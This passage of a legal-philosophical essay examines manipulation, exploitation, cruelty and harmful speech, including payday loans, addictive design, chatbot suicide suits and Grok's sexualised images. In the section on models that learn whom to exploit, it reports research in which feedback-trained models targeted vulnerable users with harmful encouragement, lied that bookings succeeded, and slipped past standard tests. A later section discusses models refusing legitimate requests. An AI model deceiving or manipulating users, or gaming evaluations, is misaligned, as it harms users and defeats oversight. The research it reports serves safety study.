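The most common objection to a general ban on manipulation is that nobody can say what it would cover. Some philosophers think manipulation cannot be defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Felicia Ackerman's view that manipulation has many typical features, such as deceptiveness and pressure, but that none is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen thinks influences fall on a continuum, with no clear boundary between manipulative influences and others. If they are right, people would have to guess which remarks were illegal, and the ban would be as open to abuse as a law against rudeness.

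A general ban would also prohibit manipulation that most people would excuse. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Honest persuasion might have been better, but few people would want a court to punish the friend.

Sunstein accepts that the everyday concept of manipulation may have no precise definition. He still proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, and argues that an approximate definition is enough to identify the forms governments should regulate. The law already uses inexact words, such as "material" in fraud and "excessive" in undue influence.

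Legislators can also avoid much of the problem by banning specific practices, as the Digital Fairness Act would. But a list of banned practices can cover too much. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives "We're sad to see you go" as an example of the shaming the proposal would prohibit. If that reading is correct, a business could break the law with a sentence most people would consider polite. A list can also miss manipulation by chatbots, which can put the same pressure on each user in different words. Buttons and countdown timers are easier to list because they look the same to every customer.

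The objection is therefore strong against a ban that would apply to friends and families, weaker against rules for businesses, and weakest against a standard that a developer sets for its own model. Most people avoid manipulating their friends without needing a definition of manipulation, and a company can train a model on clear examples of guilt trips and false urgency. If the company draws the line slightly too strictly, the harm is small, such as a blander goodbye for some users.

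## Exploitation of vulnerable people

Unlike manipulation, exploitation can profit from a person's existing situation without changing how they decide. For example, a shop owner raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 on the morning after a blizzard. The customer knows what she is buying, and she pays because she has to dig out her car.

The American philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who discusses this example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*, defined exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. *Harmful exploitation*, such as slavery, leaves the victim worse off than if the exploiter had stayed away. *Mutually advantageous exploitation* leaves both sides better off. If the shovel is worth $40 to the customer that morning, she gains $10 by buying it for $30, so any exploitation in the sale is mutually advantageous. But she would have gained $25 at the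 usual price of $15, and the $15 difference now goes to the owner.

It is hard to say what makes such a price unfair. It can't be that the exploiter gains more, because he often gains less. For example, a patient who is overcharged for a life-saving operation still gains more than the surgeon does. Wertheimer suggested comparing the price with what well-informed people would pay in a competitive market.

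John Locke had a similar idea in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a merchant could fairly sell corn at a high price in a town close to famine, if that was the going rate there and buyers could afford it. But he thought it unjust to charge a captain in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100. AI agents make it easier to raise a price because a particular buyer is in distress. A hotel's booking agent could infer from a guest's messages that her father is in the hospital across the road, and quote her a higher rate than other guests. This is generally lawful in the United States, although New York requires sellers to disclose that an algorithm used a customer's personal data to set the price.

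### How a deal can be wrong when both sides gain

Joe Horton set out the main puzzle about such deals in *The Exploitation Problem* (2019). Bob needs $1,000 for a procedure to save his eyesight. A factory owner who did nothing to cause his problem offers him the money if he will work in her sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day, without breaks. That is about 63 cents an hour, and Bob is desperate enough to accept it gladly. Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, states the puzzle as four claims that all seem true:

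1. The owner may keep her $1,000 and leave Bob alone.
2. It is wrong for her to give him the money in exchange for the sweatshop labour.
3. If one option is permissible and another is wrong, she ought to choose the permissible one rather than the wrong one.
4. It is not the case that she ought to keep the money rather than offer Bob the deal.

The first three claims imply that she ought to leave Bob to go blind rather than hire him. This contradicts the fourth claim, so at least one of the four must be false.

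Few people want to give up the fourth claim. *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* (2016) points out that people object to exploitation out of concern for the victim, and that the same concern counts against the view that it is better to do nothing for him than to exploit him.

Some philosophers therefore reject the second claim and deny that the deal is wrong. They rely on the *non-worseness claim*, which holds that if someone has a right not to deal at all, then a deal that both sides consent to and benefit from, and that harms nobody else, can't be morally worse than no deal. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* similarly argues that many supposed victims of exploitation give valid consent, and that if valid consent makes an act permissible, nobody has wronged them. This is plausible for the shovel, since $30 is not a terrible price in a blizzard, but much less plausible for Bob, because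 it would excuse almost any terms that a desperate person accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most theorists of exploitation are sceptical of the non-worseness claim, and Wertheimer himself rejected it, according to *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*.

Horton's own solution is to reject the first claim. Bob's 100 days of labour are worth far more than $1,000 to the owner, so she could give him the money for much less work in decent conditions and still break even. Horton thinks it is wrong to let someone suffer a serious harm that you could prevent at no loss to yourself, so the owner may neither exploit Bob nor ignore him. Muñoz objects that a break-even deal may not exist. Suppose the owner's only options are to keep the money, give it away or make the sweatshop deal. Keeping it now seems permissible, because helping Bob without exploiting him would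 cost her $1,000, but the sweatshop deal still looks wrong.

Muñoz instead rejects the third claim, using another of Horton's examples. A building is about to collapse on two children. A passer-by could save one child or both, but either rescue would crush both his arms. He may walk away, because nobody has to sacrifice their arms. But if he does make the sacrifice, it is wrong to save only one child. The injury would excuse him for not helping, but not for saving one child when he could save both. Yet saving one child is hardly worse than saving none.

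Muñoz argues that the same reasoning covers Bob. The difference is that helping Bob fairly would cost the owner more than exploiting him, so Muñoz also has to explain why the owner's right to avoid a loss does not include a right to profit from Bob's desperation. Muñoz's solution still seems the most convincing of the four, because it doesn't depend on what other deals are available, and because a right to refuse help does not generally imply a right to help on any terms.

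US minimum wage law would forbid the deal with Bob, but it does not cover car sales. An agent that buys used cars could search for sellers who mention that they need money by Friday and offer them half the usual price. Each seller who accepted would be better off than with no sale, and the agent's conduct would normally be legal.

Even if such deals are wrong, banning them may hurt the people they exploit. Wertheimer thought a ban could help when only one person can make the offer. A boat owner forbidden to charge a drowning man $100,000 might rescue him for a reasonable fee instead. In a competitive market, sellers have little room to cut their prices, so a ban is more likely to end the deals. The philosopher Allen Wood suggested that governments could also make people less vulnerable, for example by paying for Bob's operation.

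### Payday loans

A payday loan is a small loan that is due on the borrower's next payday. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal agency, says in *What are the costs and fees for a payday loan?* that state laws allow fees of $10 to $30 for every $100 borrowed, and that $15 is common. At that rate, someone who borrows $300 for two weeks repays $345. There are 26 two-week periods in a year, so the annual rate is 390%.

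Some states let the lender *renew* or *roll over* the loan. The borrower pays the fee, and the lender gives her another two weeks for another fee. If she renews seven times, after 16 weeks she has paid eight fees of $45, or $360, and still owes the original $300.

The same loan can therefore be a good deal or a bad one. A woman who borrows $300 to repair her car, keeps her job because of it and repays on time has spent $45 well. If she renews the loan seven times, she would probably have been better off asking her employer for an advance or taking the bus. Marginal Revolution's *Banning Payday Loans Harms Borrowers* (2021) cites CFPB figures showing that more than 80% of US payday loans in 2011 and 2012 were followed by another within 30 days.

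In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022) worked with a large payday lender to test critics' usual claim that borrowers don't foresee borrowing again. The sample was 1,205 borrowers at 41 branches in Indiana, according to J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*. The least experienced quarter underestimated how likely they were to borrow again, but the other three quarters predicted it correctly on average. This surprised the specialists in payday lending and behavioural economics whom the researchers had asked to predict the results.

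But payday borrowers who understand the risk of repeat borrowing may still need protection from it. Allcott and colleagues found that borrowers would pay a significant premium for a reward they would receive only if they avoided borrowing again, which suggests that they wanted help resisting future loans. In the economists' model, a ban on payday loans made borrowers worse off than existing regulation did, while limits on repeat borrowing might make them better off. These estimates come from a model based on one lender's customers in one state, so they are not decisive.

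Other research has produced conflicting results. In 2011, Adair Morse found that payday lenders in California reduced foreclosures after natural disasters, when many people suddenly needed cash. In the same year, Brian Melzer found that access to payday loans made it harder for people to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. Both may be right, since a payday loan can help in a single emergency but do harm when people rely on such loans regularly.

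US states regulate payday lending differently. According to Marginal Revolution, 18 had effectively banned it by 2019, many of them by capping interest. The Center for Responsible Lending, which campaigns against high-cost loans, notes that in 2010 a cap of 36% a year took effect in Arizona and voters approved one in Montana. At that rate, a two-week loan of $300 earns the lender about $4, which is too little for most payday lenders. Federal law also sets a 36% cap on loans to serving members of the military. Florida permits payday loans but makes borrowers wait 24 hours between them. A loan at 390% is lawful in much of the rest of the country.

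The UK has chosen a limit between these extremes. Since 2015, lenders there may charge no more than 0.8% a day, and interest and fees may never exceed the amount borrowed. At that rate, someone who owed £300 for 16 weeks would pay about £269 in interest. In a US state without such a limit, a law-bound agent working for a lender could identify customers likely to renew eight times and send its offers mainly to them, unless a court found this abusive under federal consumer law.

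### Products that are hard to put down

A business can also profit from people who can't stop using its product. In 2006, Genevieve Kephart lost $125,000 in one night at a casino in Indiana. She said the casino knew she was a compulsive gambler and had lured her there with free transport, a hotel room, food and alcohol. Indiana's Supreme Court held in 2010 that she had no claim. The legislature already regulated casinos in detail and let gamblers put themselves on an exclusion list, and the court would not impose a further duty on casinos.

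Video games use some of the same techniques. A *loot box* is a package of virtual items that a player buys without knowing what is inside. Belgium's gambling regulator decided in 2018 that paid loot boxes were illegal gambling. Paid loot boxes are generally lawful in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission has pursued some companies for misleading players about the odds and the cost.

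Social media companies don't charge their users, but they earn more from advertising when people stay longer. Until recently, US law barely regulated feeds that never end or videos that start automatically. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, also protects websites from liability for what their users post.

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman called Kaley. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and told the jury she was on social media all day as a child. Her lawyers blamed design features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that the jurors had to ignore the content she saw because of Section 230. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life, but she only had to prove that the companies'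 negligence was a substantial factor in her problems.

The jury found that the companies had designed and run their platforms negligently and had failed to warn users of the risks, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. The jurors were not unanimous. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking state laws on child exploitation, but that case concerned sexual material and predators more than addictive design.

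The judge in Los Angeles refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A higher court could still decide that Section 230 covers these features.

Other courts do not have to follow a jury's verdict, but this was a *bellwether* trial, a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. The News International's *‘Addictive by design’* counts hundreds of such claims in US courts. The verdict also shows how hard it can be to know in advance whether a design is lawful. No statute made an endless feed illegal. Years after Kaley started scrolling, the jury applied the general duty to take reasonable care. An adult who loses two hours of sleep every night to the same feed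 would have a much weaker case, because he has no comparable injury and a jury may think he should have put the phone down.

### Models that learn whom to exploit

An AI company can exploit its users without anyone deciding to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get approval from simulated users. The users gave the model's replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and training made the popular kinds of reply more likely. The researchers then repeated the process with the new model.

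The researchers started with a model that its developer had already trained to be safe. After a few more rounds of training, it was encouraging simulated therapy clients to take drugs or steal, because those clients gave high ratings to a chatbot that supported what they wanted to do. In another setting, users asked it to book travel, but its booking tool always failed. The users could not see the failure, and the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

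Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom had descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. This happened even when the model was not told that the users were gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change because they did not include the kind of user who triggered it.

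The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the travel setting, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

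These were small models from 2024, and the researchers acknowledged that the language models playing the users were sometimes unrealistic. But there is some evidence from real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users excessively and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. The company said one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It did not report that the model had targeted vulnerable people, so the incident supports the general worry about training on user feedback more than the specific finding about vulnerable users.

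Whether a company in this position exploits its users depends partly on what it knows. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson argues that one person exploits another only if they gain unfairly and believe, or ought to believe, that the gain wrongs the other person. Now that these results are available, a developer that trains on user ratings ought at least to check how its model treats the users who are easiest to please. US law does not specifically require this check. If a chatbot's encouragement leads to an overdose, the family may be able to sue for negligence. But if a chatbot agrees with a lonely man that his sister is selfish, because he rates such replies highly, a court is unlikely to recognise an injury. The EU's ban on AI that exploits vulnerable people would probably not apply either, because it requires significant harm.

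### Companion-chatbot laws in California and New York

Two US states have passed laws specifically about chatbots that act as friends or partners. New York's has been in force since November 2025. It requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Operators must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

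Besides its disclosure rule, California's law requires a similar procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Both laws deal mainly with suicide, self-harm and confusion about whether the chatbot is human. They do much less for an adult who is in no immediate danger and knows he is talking to software. Suppose a widower talks to a companion app every evening. After two months, the company restricts the character's memory of his wife to a premium plan that costs $40 a month, having calculated that people like him almost never cancel. He has received every required notice, and he would rather pay than lose the conversations,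 so the deal benefits him in the same way the sweatshop benefits Bob.

An early version of the California bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, which is how slot machines keep people playing, or from encouraging them to use the product more. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

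## Cruelty and harmful speech

Unlike an exploiter, who wants something from the victim, a cruel person may only want to hurt them. Suppose that on the morning of Dana's first public reading of her poems, a former friend sends her a long message mocking her voice, her weight and her worst lines. Dana cancels the reading and stops writing. The message contains only opinions and true statements, so it is neither defamation nor fraud, and Dana would have no legal claim in a typical US state.

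### When cruelty is "outrageous"

The closest thing in US law to a general rule against cruelty is the tort of *intentional infliction of emotional distress*. Most states follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US tort law, and require the victim to prove four things:

1. The defendant's conduct was extreme and outrageous.
2. He meant to cause severe emotional distress, or was reckless about causing it.
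3. His conduct did cause distress.
4. The distress was severe.

Most claims fail on the first requirement. The *Restatement* says the conduct must go "beyond all possible bounds of decency", which excludes insults, indignities and petty oppression. Its reasons are that people have to put up with some rough language and that angry people need a fairly harmless outlet.

The requirement of severe distress can defeat claims too. William Harris, a car worker in Maryland, had a stutter, and his supervisor mimicked it more than 30 times in five months. Harris said the mockery had made his nerves and his stutter worse, and a jury awarded him $28,500. In *Harris v. Jones* (1977), Maryland's highest court ruled against him because it found the evidence too weak to show that his distress was severe. The court did not decide whether the mockery was outrageous or had caused his distress.

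Some workers do win. In 1999, the Texas Supreme Court upheld damages for three women whose supervisor had spent more than two years screaming obscenities at his staff and charging at them with his fists clenched. Most workplace bullying is milder than that. A manager might invite everyone but one employee to lunch and sigh whenever she speaks. Federal law forbids harassment based on traits such as race, sex or disability, and might now help a worker like Harris, but it does not help an employee whose manager simply dislikes her.

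Courts are more likely to find conduct outrageous if the defendant knew that the victim was unusually sensitive. This gives a law-bound agent that has read ten years of Dana's posts some reason for caution, because it will know what would hurt her. But courts would rarely find a single message outrageous enough to impose liability.

### The funeral protest

The US Constitution protects some speech that a jury would find outrageous. In 2006, members of the Westboro Baptist Church, which teaches that God punishes the United States for tolerating homosexuality, picketed the funeral of Matthew Snyder, a marine who had died in Iraq. They stood on public land about 1,000 feet from the service, holding signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". Snyder's father sued, and a jury awarded him $10.9 million, which the trial judge reduced to $5 million.

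In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the protesters. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that their signs mostly addressed public issues and that they had stood where the police told them to. He also distrusted the word "outrageous", because jurors could use it to punish opinions they disliked. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the protesters could have spread their views without attacking a grieving family.

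The decision gives much less protection to cruelty about private matters. Dana's weight is not a public issue, so a state legislature might be able to let her sue. The former friend has a liberty to send the message but may not have the protesters' immunity.

### Coercive control and insult

Some legislatures have made cruelty a crime. In England and Wales, coercive control has been an offence since 2015, with a maximum sentence of five years. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant repeatedly or continuously controlled or coerced a partner, former partner or relative, that this seriously affected the victim, and that the defendant knew or ought to have known it would. The effect is serious if the victim feared violence at least twice, or suffered enough alarm or distress to disrupt their daily life.

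Each act in a pattern of coercive control can be legal by itself. A husband may text his wife every hour to ask where she is, choose her clothes and turn down her friends' invitations. Parliament made the pattern a crime because a victim can lose almost all her freedom without anyone hitting her. In the United States, California lets judges issue restraining orders over coercive control, but most states have not made it a crime.

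An offence that depends on a pattern is difficult for an AI agent to detect. If the husband asked an agent to send one text and, an hour later, to decline one invitation, each request would look innocent. An agent that forgot earlier requests could help him commit a crime without recognising it. The law would not help Priya even if an agent detected the pattern, because her flatmate is not her partner or relative.

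Insult is itself a crime in Germany. The maximum sentence is normally one year in prison, or two if the insult is public, though most offenders pay fines. Courts must weigh the victim's honour against freedom of expression. In 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court overturned rulings that denied the politician Renate Künast protection against abusive Facebook comments, because the lower courts had not weighed the two properly. A German court might well convict Dana's former friend for the remarks about her weight, but harsh criticism of the poems would be legal.

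A law like Germany's can also do harm. In 2021, police in Hamburg searched a flat after someone called the city's interior minister a "Pimmel" (roughly, a dick) on Twitter. A court later held that the search was unlawful. Americans who oppose making insult a crime fear this kind of use. But Germany is still a free country with lively political debate, so a democratic legislature can choose whether to make insult a crime.

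### Incitement, threats and hateful speech

Other speech harms people by persuading its audience to act. The US test for when a government may punish such speech comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a leader of the Ku Klux Klan, had told a rally in Ohio that the group might have to take revenge on the government. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to inciting imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

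A man who urges an angry crowd outside a mosque to burn it down can go to prison. A blogger who writes that people should burn mosques some day probably can't, because nothing he advocates is imminent. The imminence test suits speakers in front of crowds better than it suits chatbots, because a chatbot could encourage one resentful man every night for two months without calling for immediate violence in any single reply.

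Threats have a separate test. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer in Colorado he had never met, making new accounts each time she blocked him. One message told her to die. She stopped walking alone and cancelled some performances. A jury convicted Counterman of stalking after the trial court asked only how a reasonable person would understand his messages. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats of violence. Justice Elena Kagan explained that a purely objective test might deter people from lawful speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, thought the new rule protected threats too much.

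AI systems raise the same problem here as they do with fraud. If an agent sends threats that its principal never reads, a court may find it hard to identify anyone who consciously disregarded a risk.

These tests leave most hateful speech lawful in the United States. An American may publish an essay arguing that an ethnic group is stupid and should leave the country. In Germany, the essay could be a crime if it incited hatred against the group or attacked its members' human dignity. False health claims are also mostly lawful in the United States when nobody is selling anything, partly because the First Amendment protects many false statements. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that advertises a fake cancer cure, but not against a man who recommends apricot kernels for cancer to his followers because he believes they work. A law-bound agent would write the man's posts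 if he asked, including versions in fifty different voices.

### The UK's "legal but harmful" duties

The UK government tried to address lawful speech of this kind in its Online Safety Bill of March 2022. The bill would have required the largest platforms to assess the risk to adults from kinds of legal content that ministers would list, such as abuse and material promoting self-harm or eating disorders. Each platform would then have had to state how it treated that content and apply its policy consistently, but it could have chosen to leave all of it up.

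Opponents thought platforms would remove too much out of caution. Kemi Badenoch, then a candidate to lead the Conservative Party, said the bill was legislating for hurt feelings. Others objected to ministers drawing up a list of speech that was legal but officially undesirable. Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, dropped the duties concerning adults in November 2022. She kept the duties to protect children and added a requirement that large platforms let adults filter out some kinds of content.

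Supporters of the original duties said the bill had not banned any legal speech, and that without those duties platforms could ignore the harm. Samaritans, a suicide prevention charity, argued that dangerous content about suicide is still harmful after a reader turns 18. Labour's Lucy Powell called the change a major weakening of the bill.

Opponents had a good point about over-removal, since a platform that can be fined heavily for leaving something up but not for taking it down will tend to take it down. But filters only protect people from reading harmful material. If hundreds of strangers mock a woman's appearance, she can hide the posts from herself, but her colleagues and children can still read them. The Online Safety Act 2023 did make some previously legal conduct a crime, including encouraging someone to seriously harm themselves.

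### Chatbots and suicide

In the United States, encouraging suicide is partly protected speech. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse in Minnesota, pretended online to be a suicidal young woman and urged two people to kill themselves. Both later died by suicide. Minnesota's Supreme Court held in 2014 that the state could punish assisting a suicide, but struck down the parts of the state's law that banned encouraging or advising one. Families who sue AI companies over a suicide must therefore explain why the companies are liable for words that a person might be free to say.

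In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company that lets users talk to fictional characters. Her son Sewell Setzer had died by suicide at 14 after months of conversations with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. The companies argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes because users have a right to receive it. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, though she allowed Character.AI to rely on its users' First Amendment rights.

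The parties then settled, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026 and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. The companies settled several other families' suits at the same time. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026).

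The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

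In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve such cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that lawyers expected at least 50. The judge approved the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, and the litigation could last for years.

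A case about a mass shooting may produce a ruling on speech sooner. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University in 2025 says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her claims (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI replies that it isn't liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 25 November 2026 that the company had asked the court to dismiss the amended suits too.

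A good reason to give chatbot output some constitutional protection is that, without it, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, and its citizens would lose information they are entitled to read. But protecting users' access to ideas doesn't require protecting every design decision. A court can ask whether a company should have made its chatbot end a conversation or offer a crisis line without deciding which opinions the chatbot may express. Judge Conway made a similar distinction when she let the product claims proceed only to the extent that they concerned the app's design. The distinction is hard to apply, though, because redesigning a chatbot usually means changing what it says.

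Most of these suits concern deaths, but a November 2026 case concerns a 13-year-old girl, Emma, who did not attempt suicide. Her parents allege that Google's Gemini chatbot helped her plan her suicide and hide her distress from her family. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* reports that her claims include infliction of emotional distress and a violation of California's companion chatbot law. Google says it has long shown hotline information to people in crisis and has built the same protections into its AI search features. If Emma wins, companies may become liable for conversations that cause severe distress but no physical injury, though an adult whom a chatbot only made more miserable would still be unlikely to win.

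### Sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, edited the photos to show women in bikinis or transparent clothes and posted the results publicly, often in replies to the women themselves.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over eleven days. About 65% were sexualised, which implies around 3 million in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group estimated that about 23,000 of these showed children. These figures overstate the number of victims, though even a small fraction of 3 million would be a great many people. The count includes images that Grok invented from a text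 prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and the researchers counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, according to The Daily Aus's *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

Only some of these images were clearly illegal. Sexual images of children are a crime almost everywhere. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish a realistic fake nude of an identifiable adult without their consent. But it does not cover a fake image of a woman in a bikini, or a fake nude that its maker never publishes. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) points out that EU law had mainly dealt with how such images spread on platforms rather than with the tools that make them.

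In mid-January 2026, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people in images. A UK offence of creating intimate images without consent came into force the next month. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act to ban AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent.

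The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A company may not offer a system if either of these is true:

1. Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
2. Users can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical changes, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and correct misuse.

A business that uses an AI system breaks the rule only if it intends to make the material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

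The ban does not cover all the images that caused the outcry. One well-known image showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. The regulation's preamble excludes partly nude images in which the intimate parts stay covered, so an app may apparently still make that picture. Legislators had some reason for the exclusion, because a broader rule could have covered apps that let customers try on swimwear. But customers who use those apps consent to the images, unlike Busch.

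EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the harm is real but argues that legislators rushed the ban through the wrong process. Enforcement has also started slowly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that on the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators. By October, Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, had still not decided whether X broke the law in January.

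Minnesota passed a similar law, which took effect on 1 August 2026. It forbids companies to let users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image of intimate parts that the photo did not show. xAI sued, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment, and the US Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A district judge refused to suspend the law, but a federal appeals court suspended it on 2 October while the case continues (MPR News, 2026, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*). The appeals court's one-sentence order gave no reasons (CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*).

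A law-bound agent would therefore have to refuse to make a fake nude from a woman's photograph for a client in Paris but might do it for one in Minneapolis, even though the woman is wronged in the same way in both cases.

### How often models write lawful abuse

Developers' own rules prevent much, but not all, of the abuse that the law would allow. For its GPT-5 system card in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model on difficult conversations based on real use. The tests for non-violent hate involved material that would mostly be lawful in the United States. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave a reply that broke OpenAI's rules in about 12% of these tests, and an older model, o3, did so in about 16%. OpenAI had chosen cases that its models handled badly, so the rate in ordinary use would be far lower. Newer models have since replaced both.

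Developers subject to the same US law produce models that respond very differently to antisemitic and extremist claims. In January 2026, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, published scores for how well six models recognised and countered such claims. Anthropic's Claude scored 80 out of 100 and Grok 21. The league's definition of antisemitism is disputed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

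A small change to a model's instructions can lead it to produce hateful speech. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X for several hours. xAI apologised and blamed an update containing instructions not to be afraid of offending people. None of this was a crime in the United States, so a purely legal test would have given xAI no reason to remove the instructions.

### Is refusing lawful speech censorship?

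Some people object that a company censors its users when its model refuses to write something legal. If a few companies' models come to draft most of what people publish, and they all refuse to express certain opinions, they could keep those opinions out of public debate almost as effectively as a ban. Voters can't remove the people who wrote the models' rules. Models also refuse legitimate requests. A history teacher may need a summary of Nazi propaganda, and a novelist may need a convincing racist character.

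Mill's principle covered social pressure as well as law, so it isn't enough to reply that the First Amendment restrains only governments. A better reply is that a refusal restricts the user less than a ban does. A user whose AI model won't write an essay can still write and publish it himself, while a platform that deletes the essay stops others from reading it there. AI companies also have a free speech argument. If a model's output is partly the company's speech, as some companies suggest when families sue them, forcing a company to produce hateful jokes would raise a constitutional problem too.

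The objection is serious when a model won't explain the case against immigration or describe what a racist movement believes, because people need to understand views they may want to reject. But it is weak when the model refuses to help someone hurt a particular person. Dana's former friend can form and publish any opinion about poetry without an assistant helping her find the cruellest thing to say about Dana's weight.

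## Betrayal of trust and confidences

Dana's former friend knew how to hurt her because she had once trusted him. Suppose that while they were still close, she told him she was in treatment for an eating disorder, and he later mentioned it to three other poets over dinner. He meant no harm and what he said was true, but he betrayed her.

*Betrayal* means breaking the trust that someone has placed in you because of your relationship. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in 1986. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they relied on his habits, not his goodwill.

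Betrayal differs from both lying and breach of contract. Dana's friend betrayed her without lying, while a stranger who lies about the age of a rug betrays nobody. A builder who abandons a job for a better-paid one breaks a contract, and the customer can claim the extra cost of replacing him. A man who has an affair with his brother's wife betrays his brother without breaking any contract between them.

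### Why most betrayals have no remedy

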